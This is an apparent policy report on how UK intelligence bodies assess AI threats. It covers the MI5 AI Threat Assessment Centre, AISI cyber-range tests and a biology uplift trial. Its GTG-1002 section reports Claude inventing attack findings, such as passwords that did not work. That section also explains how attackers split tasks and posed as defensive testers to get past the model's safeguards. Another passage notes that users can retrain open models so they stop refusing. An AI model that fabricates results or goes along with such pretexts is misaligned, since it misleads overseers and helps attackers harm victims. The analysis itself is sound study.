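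Five months earlier, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported an NCSC judgement that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws at scale across critical infrastructure by 2028. The move from "likely" in June to "highly likely" in November is not in itself evidence of growing alarm, because a single attack would fulfil the November judgement, while the June one requires many.

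### A worked example with invented numbers

For a rare and complicated attack, analysts can break the attack into steps and estimate the chance of completing each one. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose 100 groups want a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Over a fixed period, each has a 0.1 chance of getting the knowledge, a 0.2 chance of then getting the materials, a 0.05 chance of then making a working weapon, and a 0.3 chance of then releasing it successfully.

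On average, 10 of the 100 groups get the knowledge and 2 of those get the materials. Multiplying by 0.05 leaves 0.1 groups with a working product, and multiplying by 0.3 leaves 0.03 successful attacks, or about three if the same period could be repeated 100 times.

If AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge to 0.4 and changes nothing else, the expected number of successes rises to 0.12. If AI also doubles the chance of making a working product, the expected number rises to 0.24.

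| Case | Knowledge | Materials | Product | Release | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.03 | About 3% |
| AI helps with knowledge | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.12 | About 11% |
| AI also helps with production | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 | About 21% |

The last column assumes that each group succeeds or fails independently. On the yardstick, the first case is a remote chance and the second is highly unlikely. The third falls just above the "highly unlikely" range, but "highly unlikely" is still the closest term. An assessment that used only these terms would therefore hide that the risk nearly doubles between the second case and the third.

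The calculation also shows why uplift at one step can matter less than it seems. Even if AI gave all 100 groups the knowledge, the expected number of successes would be only 0.3, because most groups would still fail to make the weapon. Arguments about whether chatbots help terrorists are often about which step is the hardest.

The biggest weakness is that the steps are not independent. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance of success among groups that have passed the earlier steps, and AI changes which groups those are. Without AI, the 10 groups that get the knowledge probably include trained scientists, who are also more skilled in a laboratory. The 30 groups that AI adds may have no laboratory experience. If their chance of making a working product is 0.01, they add only 0.018 expected successes, and the total is 0.048, well below 0.12.

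The dependence can also increase the risk. A model that explains the science well may also suggest where to buy materials and help to correct mistakes in production. If the figures for the materials and production steps both double as knowledge rises, the total is 0.48. The same improvement in knowledge can produce a total of 0.048 or 0.48, depending on who receives the help and what else the model can do for them.

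The calculation leaves out several other factors. The number of groups may rise, because people who once thought such a weapon was out of reach may start to want it. The police may arrest a group at any step, but their chances could fall if the group can ask a chatbot for help instead of approaching a scientist who might report it. The calculation also counts an attack that kills ten people the same as one that starts an epidemic. LBC reported that McCallum listed the possibility of AI generating new pathogens as a separate risk from the spread of existing knowledge, and a count of successful attacks would not distinguish between the two.

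Finally, each number is uncertain. If the production figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, the answer varies tenfold even before the effect of AI is included. The method is still useful because it shows which figure matters most and who might know it. No single organisation can fill in the whole row. MI5 may know how many groups are interested, AISI can test what a beginner can learn from a model, and the police may hear about suspicious purchases.

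### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

AITAC brings some of these organisations together. UA.News lists AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, as contributors. MI6 is not on any of the published lists, although it would be a natural source of intelligence on what foreign governments and groups intend to do with AI. McCallum announced the centre on 13 October 2026, though CNA reported that MI5 had launched it earlier in the year.

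He said its all-source assessments would "separate the bluster from the realities". El Balad reported that he told journalists it would study emerging trends and work out how Britain could best understand and rank the different AI threats. Part of the purpose was to stop departments from confusing people with conflicting assessments. Ministers would still decide how to respond.

AITAC is the third centre of its kind at MI5, after one for terrorism and one for threats from foreign states. The oldest is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre. According to an older UK government guide, it assesses the threat from international terrorism, and such assessments include a threat level, a one-word summary for the public. In April 2026 Britain raised its national level to "severe", meaning an attack in the next six months is highly likely, according to Știrile ProTV's *Șeful MI5 avertizează că amenințările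 la adresa Marii Britanii au crescut*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

A useful threat level for AI would be hard to produce. "Severe" works for terrorism because it refers to one kind of event, and the police and stadium managers know roughly how to respond. An AI threat level would have to combine propaganda, hacking and biological weapons, which have different likelihoods and need different responses. A ranking of separate threats makes more sense and is closer to what McCallum described.

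Unlike the two older centres, which each study a type of adversary, the new centre covers AI, a technology that any adversary can use. A terrorist who plans an attack with a chatbot could be a matter for the terrorism centre or AITAC, and a Chinese hacking tool that uses AI could be relevant to AITAC, the state threats centre and the NCSC. Nobody has explained publicly how these bodies will divide the work.

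MI5's case for hosting the centre rests on its experience of judging threats. McCallum said that in 30 years he had received reports of "untold thousands" of threats and learned to assess them soberly, and that neither he nor MI5 was easy to alarm. That experience is useful for judging whether a terrorist's boast about AI is credible, but less useful for judging what a model can do, which is why AISI's part in the centre is so important. It is less useful still when there is no human adversary.

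MI5 has not said publicly who runs AITAC, how many people work there, what it costs or what it has produced. AISI is much more open. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and it publishes its research. Some secrecy about AITAC is reasonable, since details of its staff could help a foreign intelligence service. But its total budget or a list of the subjects it covers would reveal much less, and without that information outsiders cannot tell whether the centre is a large team with its own analysts or a few people who circulate other organisations' papers.

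### What the chiefs told the Cabinet

In the same month, McCallum, Metreweli and Keast-Butler briefed the Cabinet together on security threats, including those from AI. McCallum reportedly told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. The three chiefs warned that it could become one of the biggest threats to national security in the coming years, and that hostile states, terrorist groups and individual extremists might use it to harm Britain. This account comes from a Times report relayed by Okaz, so the chiefs' exact words are uncertain.

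The briefing was part of a roughly annual review of threats, not a response to an imminent danger. One minister nevertheless compared the moment to the early stages of the Covid pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when there were warning signs and governments did too little. The comparison is a fair argument for preparing, but ministers cannot use it to judge how likely a disaster is, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget those that did not, such as warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor".

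McCallum's reported remark has the same limitation. Ministers can learn from it where to direct their attention, but not how likely any particular harm is. A danger can deserve the most attention because it is probable, because it would be catastrophic, or because the government has neglected it, and each reason calls for a different response. McCallum was more careful in his public speech, where he said that AI-assisted bioweapons, the misuse that worried him most, were "not yet realised". He may have been equally careful with ministers in the parts of the briefing that did not reach the press.

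An earlier Cabinet briefing on AI took place in April 2023, when Sir Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, described the technology's potential uses and risks to Rishi Sunak's ministers, according to The Independent's *GCHQ chief’s warning to ministers over risks of AI* (2023). Downing Street gave few details but mentioned disinformation. By 2026 all three chiefs were giving the warning, and the reported concerns had widened to include attacks by states and terrorists.

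At the end of November, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. No public evidence shows whether the October briefing led to the committee. By then, Burnham had also received a separate warning from AISI and was dealing with a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

### One agreed assessment or several

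McCallum argues for a common assessment. Without one, AISI might tell the health secretary that a model could help to make a pathogen, while the NCSC tells the technology secretary that AI dangers are mostly familiar. The two ministers may then spend a meeting arguing about the facts when they should be deciding what to do. A minister with several assessments can also choose the one that supports a policy he or she already prefers.

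An agreed paper can mislead by hiding disagreement. Suppose AISI's specialists put the chance of some attack at 60 per cent and MI5's put it at 20 per cent. If they settle on 40, they will call the attack a "realistic possibility" in the paper, which neither group believes. The minister needs to know about the disagreement, because it may depend on a fact that someone could check, such as whether beginners can follow a model's instructions in a real laboratory.

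Agreement can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Four organisations that sign the same paper may all be relying on one AISI test, so a flaw in that test would mislead all four. Officials may stop raising doubts once senior people have settled on a view. The British assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002 are the standard example of an agreed judgement that was badly wrong.

In its common standards, PHIA tells analysts to resist pressure to fit their findings to a policy, and to test competing explanations, especially when they are very uncertain or when an improbable event would do great harm. Both conditions apply to much of AI. Analysts should include contradictory evidence when it significantly affects a judgement, and say whether their view has changed since the last assessment. They should also tell readers when two organisations cannot agree on something significant. They keep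 a fully referenced copy of each paper so that a later inquiry can trace a judgement to its evidence.

The JIC's review is another check, but the JIC also aims for agreed assessments, so its review can add pressure to compromise as well as fresh criticism. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the JIO and could ask whether anyone disagreed with an assessment.

These rules are sensible, and the duty to report disagreement answers the strongest objection to a single assessment. But outsiders can rarely see whether analysts follow them. AITAC has published no papers, so nobody outside government knows whether it records dissent in the main text, puts it in a footnote or leaves it out. It could publish short unclassified versions of some judgements, as the NCSC does, with confidence ratings and a note of any disagreement.

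In practice, AITAC has not become the only source of advice. In late November AISI wrote directly to Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's conclusion, which begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" and says that AI capabilities "could" advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. "Could" has no defined probability on the yardstick. A minister would also want to know whether "highly uncertain" means a middling probability, low confidence or both.

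AISI's scientists would have given Burnham a clearer warning if they had used the analysts' vocabulary. Even so, there is a good case for letting them write to him directly. If AITAC's agreed paper ever plays down something they have seen in their own tests, they can tell the Prime Minister by letter without first persuading MI5. Burnham also asked AISI to publish this letter, which lets outside experts challenge its reasoning.

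## Hostile use of AI by terrorists, criminals and states

The evidence is much stronger for some kinds of AI misuse than for others. MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI, and the FBI has described break-ins by hackers who used it. Testers have shown that the newest models can take over a well-defended network in a simulation. An AI-assisted biological weapon is feared but so far hypothetical.

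Evidence that someone used AI does not by itself show uplift. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for facts he could have found with a search engine has misused AI, but it has not made him more dangerous.

### Terrorists and propaganda

McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists "seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies", according to LBC. He added that drones using AI gave this "a new twist".

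His statement is the best public evidence of terrorist misuse in Britain, because MI5 itself investigates the suspects. But he did not say how many cases there were, which models the suspects used or whether AI improved any of their plans. "Seeking" could describe a competent planner or someone whose chatbot refused to answer. MI5 has good reasons to be vague, since details could prejudice a trial or show other terrorists which methods work.

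The evidence on propaganda is more limited. McCallum warned that AI could produce tailored radicalising material, but he did not describe anyone it had radicalised. Such a case would be hard to prove, because people who turn to violence have usually read many things and talked to many people. He also said that authoritarian states' trolls "aren't geniuses" and succeed only if the public lets them. AI lets trolls write far more messages, but it does not necessarily help them persuade more people.

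### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and told the victims and the authorities. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

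The hackers chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small tasks, which copies of Claude then carried out. They told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company, so each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at about four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it.

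Many security researchers were sceptical. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have broken into their networks. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the campaign. Anthropic also did not publish its evidence that China was responsible.

Critics also doubted that the attack was as new as Anthropic claimed. The hackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, and attackers have used scripts to automate dull work for decades. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures how much of the work the model did, but the remainder may have included the hardest decisions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused people who raised the alarm of wanting regulation that would suppress open models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells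 AI to defenders and argued in the same report that they should use more of it.

Anthropic also had to correct the claim in its announcement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The company changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company that wanted only to advertise its model's power would probably have left this out.

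The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described, though the attribution depends on Anthropic's word. By late 2026 the NCSC, the FBI and Google were all reporting that attackers used AI agents in this way, which makes the method much easier to believe, but they have not confirmed the details of GTG-1002 itself.

### State attacks on British infrastructure

The NCSC managed more than 200 cyber incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. Richard Horne said in a lecture reported by RUSI that the NCSC believed about 75 per cent were linked to states. He named Russia, China and Iran among the states responsible for such attacks.

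These numbers show how often hostile states attack Britain, but Horne gave no figure for how often they use AI to do so. The numbers also cover only incidents that came to the NCSC's attention, and a state that breaks into a power company's network to wait for a future war will try not to be noticed.

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reported that, across all sectors in the year to the end of August, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of genuine accounts. Dividing the 200 infrastructure incidents by the 337 would not give infrastructure's share, because the two periods overlap for only nine months.

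NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In a May 2026 speech reported by KSAT, Keast-Butler said that people were weaponising algorithms "often just below the threshold of traditional warfare". She described Russia's attacks on infrastructure and democratic processes at length, but KSAT's report does not identify a specific Russian operation in which AI was decisive.

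### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

According to The National, Burnham told broadcasters on 3 December 2026 that cyber attacks had surged in recent weeks. Most of the evidence for this dates from only a few weeks before he spoke.

On 22 September the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He reported much the same on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, he reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though it did not publish a number. These accounts are compatible, because victims take time to discover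 an intrusion and longer to report it.

It blamed the rise on agentic offensive frameworks, which connect an AI model to conventional hacking tools so that the model can plan an attack, read the results and try again. Security professionals wrote them to test their clients' defences. The NCSC said attackers were combining the frameworks with cheap, capable open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

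The most widely used framework was Artex. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November, and the Greek news site Enikos reported the main cases. Hackers using Artex stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also broke into an online backup company and used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Artex can take an attacker from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI post quoted in Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026).

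The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses behind these attacks were new, that the tools gave attackers only what a typical criminal could already get, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later versions may be quieter.

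Security companies provide the only public numbers. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms, and The Business Times published the results in *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Many said attacks rose by 30 to 100 per cent in October 2026, compared with either October 2025 or the rest of 2026. Kroll, a consultancy, recorded a 72 per cent rise on the previous October, and Booz Allen Hamilton recorded 27 per cent. The Israeli firm Sygnia reported that attacks had tripled.

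Some firms disagreed. Sophos and Huntress said their incident counts were flat, although Sophos's billable hours rose by 23 per cent. Rapid7 handled 41 per cent more incidents but no more severe ones, and its vice-president was wary of claims that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders.

The firms also counted different things. Some counted incidents they had handled and others counted calls for help. Calls can exaggerate a rise, because victims whom one busy firm turns away will call several others. On 29 October alone, Sygnia refused as many victims as it had from January to June. These firms also profit when potential customers are frightened. Still, the rise is probably real, because most of the firms reported it and the FBI and the NCSC described the same tools. Burnham was right that attacks had increased, but it is much less clear how far serious harm had.

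The best-known British case shows how hard it is to tell whether AI was involved. On 26 November an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions led officials to shut down online benefit and pension services as a precaution, though payments continued. In *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Alexander Martin reported that Burnham told MPs the speed and nature of the attack "does indicate" that the attackers had used AI tools, but said later in the same answer that the government was confirming it. Downing Street's statement said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI.

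Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. The government has not named a suspect, an AI tool or the agency that made the judgement. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly warned that the claim was not a completed forensic finding. AI use is likely, given how many similar attacks the NCSC was seeing that month, but the DWP case adds little to the evidence for a wider trend until investigators publish more.

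### Simulated attacks at the AI Security Institute

AISI studies model capabilities that attackers are not yet known to have used. Its engineers build simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and give a model a goal inside them. Every model faces the same network, and nobody is harmed if the model succeeds.

One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended corporate network with a planned route of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. A model has to finish many different tasks in sequence, so skill at one kind of hacking is not enough. In results published in March 2026, AISI gave several models the same computing budget. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April, with a larger budget, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It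 did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

AISI then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the Zero Energy results, which were published on 1 December. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Zero Energy imitates a firm that does sensitive research, with separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route to the goal. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

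| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* gave more dramatic figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, which presumably describe the fastest run. It also quoted Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, as saying that the models got past the defences the first time his staff tested them and that he had expected the tests to last much longer. The models formed theories about how the defences worked, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

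AISI listed many limits of its test. It had disabled the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the task easier than AISI had intended. The network had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

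Some of these differences could make a real network easier to attack. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The most important thing the test lacked was probably an alert security team, since a model that spends 15 hours experimenting on a network gives defenders many chances to notice it.

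AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps a person, because it tested the model without a human user. An expert might steer the model past mistakes and finish sooner. A beginner would gain a great deal if the model needed only a goal, but the public cannot use the version AISI tested. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter safeguards and that users needed extra vetting for wider access.

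This explains most of the difference between AISI's findings and what the NCSC sees in real attacks. The best models devised new techniques in the simulation, while criminals attacking real networks use cheaper models to exploit old weaknesses. Criminals could therefore do what the simulation showed once the models available to them catch up, but nobody knows how long that will take. In June the Five Eyes' cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might catch up quickly.

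Attackers may keep an advantage for a while even if both sides have the same models. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a mistake by an agent that can change a hospital's live systems could shut down a ward.

### Biological weapons

McCallum gives more weight to AI-assisted bioweapons than to any other misuse, although they are "not yet realised" and he gave no probability for them. The most likely reason is their severity, since an organisation can usually restore its computers after a cyber attack, while a contagious disease can kill people far from where it began. He cannot have been ranking dangers by how often they occur, because AI-assisted cyber attacks were already happening when he spoke.

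He said unskilled attackers might gain capability if companies' guardrails "do not function as intended", so the protection he had in mind is largely outside MI5's control.

The best public experiment on beginners is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Over several weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

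Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could easily hide a real effect. By a rough calculation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about nine percentage points lower to six points higher than without it. A six-point increase would nearly double the rate, so the trial makes a huge effect unlikely but doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

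The results on individual tasks give some reason to suspect a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the widest gap in growing cells, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect, and lower figures, which would mean it made success less likely.

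A larger problem is that the participants used models from mid-2025, and companies have released several generations since. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that its successor always solved. Progress in hacking may not carry over to biology, though. A model can practise hacking on a computer and see at once whether an attack worked, but it cannot do laboratory work itself, and a beginner may not notice or be able to describe what has gone wrong. Better models would have to overcome this by giving clearer instructions or by interpreting photographs and results.

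The trial also left out parts of a real plot, since the participants had a laboratory and supplies and did not have to hide from the police. A real group might have more time, stronger motivation or a member with scientific training. The results therefore mainly concern the knowledge and production steps of an attack. They do not apply to McCallum's separate fear that AI could generate new pathogens, because that would probably involve skilled people.

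No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict McCallum's warning, because it measured what beginners achieved with models that are now old, and he was talking about what could happen if safeguards fail. Ministers would learn more about how worried to be from a new trial than from another speech by either side. But the 2025 trial took about six months to go from the laboratory to publication, so a new one may also be out of date when it appears.

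### What companies, services and testers can see

The information needed to recognise a threat may be split between an AI company, MI5 and AISI. If a man asks a chatbot a series of questions about dangerous microbes, the company can read the questions but may not know whether he is a student. MI5 may know that he has told a friend he wants to kill people, but not that he has been talking to a chatbot. AISI can find out, without knowing about him, whether the model's answers would help him.

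| | Sees well | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, answers and accounts on its own models | Who the user really is, what he does on other models and what he does offline |
| Intelligence service | Suspects' intentions, contacts and purchases, and the damage victims report | People who have not yet attracted suspicion |
| Tester | What a model can do, including with its safeguards off | Who wants to use that ability, and for what |

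Intelligence services learn things about terrorism that AI companies do not. A chatbot user can lie about his purpose, as the GTG-1002 hackers did when they posed as security testers. An informant inside his group or a search of his home can show what he really intends. MI5 can also investigate a suspect who never uses AI, or who uses models from three companies and looks harmless on each.

The services have a smaller advantage in cyber security. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by watching its own accounts, and there is no public evidence that an intelligence service had warned it. Security companies can see inside thousands of victims' networks, and some technology firms see even more. Google runs AI models and has a large team that tracks hackers. According to Blaze Media, that team reported in November that attackers were using AI to work out which flaws security updates had fixed and to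 attack organisations that had not yet installed the updates.

Government agencies still have some information that is hard to get elsewhere. GCHQ can combine victims' reports with intercepted communications, which is partly why Horne could say that states were probably behind about 150 infrastructure incidents. A company may recognise a hacking group by its tools without knowing which official gave the order. But the public rarely sees the evidence for such judgements, so outsiders cannot tell how often a service is only repeating what companies have told it. McCallum did not say whether an AI company's report alerted MI5 to any of the terrorists it caught.

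### How openly available models change the answer

Anyone can download the weights of an open model. A person who runs the model on their own computer sends nothing to the developer, so the developer cannot see how the model is used or cut off access. The user can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

States are already using AI for hostile purposes. The NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models to suit their intelligence needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The NCSC did not say how it found out, but the case is probably the clearest public example of a service knowing something that the model's developer could not have learned from its own records.

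Artex is an in-between case. It can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the Chinese company DeepSeek, so some of its users leave traces with those companies. Users who buy access from an illegal reseller are harder to identify, because the company may see only the reseller's account. Artex's original developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October after reports of criminal use, but other people already had copies. The FBI issued its alert the following month.

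Testers can examine an open model without asking its developer for access, an advantage over closed models. However, they can test only the versions they can obtain, and a copy that Russian hackers have secretly retrained may be able to do things the original could not.

As open models improve, intelligence services become more important relative to AI companies, because human sources, intercepted messages and reports from victims do not depend on a developer's records. But the services also lose evidence. When a suspect uses a commercial chatbot, the company may hold records that investigators can seek. If he runs an open model on a laptop, investigators may have no records to seek until they have identified him and seized the laptop.

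## Judging rival states' AI programmes and checking agreements

Outsiders can observe part of a foreign government's AI programme. Satellites can photograph its largest data centres, and anyone can test the models the country's companies release. Outsiders learn much less about unreleased models or how leaders intend to use them. These gaps limit how well an intelligence service can judge a rival's progress, and which promises about AI one government can check without the other's help.

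### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model requires specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. Sales and customs records give a rough count of the chips a country has imported. A large data centre needs a connection to the grid or its own power station, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite photographs. Job advertisements, research papers and released models give clues about what the staff are working on.

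Even evidence that analysts can count, such as chip orders, can be misread. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese firms were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence. He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But firms might also order few because Chinese chips had become good enough, because their government had told them to buy Chinese, or because they were renting computers abroad. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where a satellite survey of Chinese territory would have missed any training.

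| Evidence | What outsiders can learn | What a human source might add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Legal imports, and some smuggling | Secret purchases, and how well domestic chips work |
| Buildings and power | Location, size and rough electricity use | Who uses the site, and for what |
| Hiring and papers | Research interests and some methods | Work that managers have told staff not to publish |
| Released models | Abilities, through direct tests | Abilities of models the company has held back |
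| Leaders' intentions | Speeches and published plans | Private orders, doubts and disagreements |

MI6 could contribute most in the right-hand column. An engineer might explain how a company trained its latest model, and a purchasing manager might know that a supposedly commercial data centre has a military customer. Neither would necessarily know what the country's leaders want. An official close to the leadership might, but leaders often haven't decided what to do with a technology that is still changing.

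Another weakness of human sources on AI is that their information goes out of date quickly. A training method that an engineer describes in January may be obsolete by July. MI6 would also need officers who know enough about machine learning to ask the right questions, which is one practical reason for Metreweli's interest in recruiting technologists.

### An estimate from one building

Suppose satellite photographs and grid records suggest that a new site holds 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip from 2022. An analyst can estimate how much training the site could do by multiplying four numbers.

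Each chip can perform about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, so 100,000 of them can perform 10^20. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40 per cent of this maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The imagined site could therefore support a training run about 17 times as large. That run would take 29 days to pass 10^26 operations, a threshold some American laws use to identify frontier models.

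An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts. Including the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so a site with 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts. This is roughly the average demand of half a million British homes, and it would be very hard to hide.

The result is only a rough estimate. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent and the run could last from 60 to 150 days, the total ranges from about 1.6 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26. Engineers can also train with lower-precision numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100 and could raise the upper figure to 1.3 × 10^27. Even an analyst who knew the exact number of chips would be uncertain about the total by a factor of about eight.

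Often the analyst knows only how much electricity a site uses. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a 150-megawatt site might be much more capable with them than with H100s.

None of this shows what the chips are doing, which is the most important question. The owner could be training one very large model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering questions from millions of customers, and these activities can draw similar amounts of power. The calculation gives an upper limit on what the site could train in a given time. An analyst who reports that limit as the size of an actual model is assuming that the whole site was used to train one model for all of that time.

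### What better methods do to the estimate

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

The difference between the ends of that range compounds over time. The table shows how many H100s a state would need in two years to do what 100,000 can do today in 100 days.

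| Halving time | Gain per year | Chips needed after two years | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 30,000 | 46 megawatts |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 12,500 | 19 megawatts |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |

A 46-megawatt site is still conspicuous, but a 5-megawatt site looks like any of the many ordinary commercial data centres in a large country. An analyst asked whether a rival could secretly match today's best models in two years might reasonably answer "highly unlikely" or "likely", depending on which row is right.

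The rows showing slower progress may be the better guide to small secret programmes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from methods that help most at very large scale, so a state with few chips would benefit less. However, these studies mostly measured how well models predict text, so they leave out much of the recent progress from later training, such as rewarding models for solving problems.

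The gains also differ between countries, and a rival may keep its best methods secret. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it reported that the main training run had used 2,048 chips for about two months. Many Western observers were surprised by how little computing that was. They learned the figure from DeepSeek's published paper, but it left out earlier experiments, and they disagreed about how much computing those had used. If DeepSeek had been a secret state laboratory, a foreign service would have needed a source inside it to learn the figure.

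### Where China stands

The American intelligence services ranked China as the most capable competitor in AI in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the fullest recent public judgement of rival states' AI programmes by any Western government. They called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to senators.

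Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, gave figures for the missile threat but not for AI. She said five countries could together threaten the United States with more than 16,000 missiles by 2035, up from more than 3,000. On AI, she gave China's rank but did not estimate how far behind it was, how many chips it had or how quickly it was improving.

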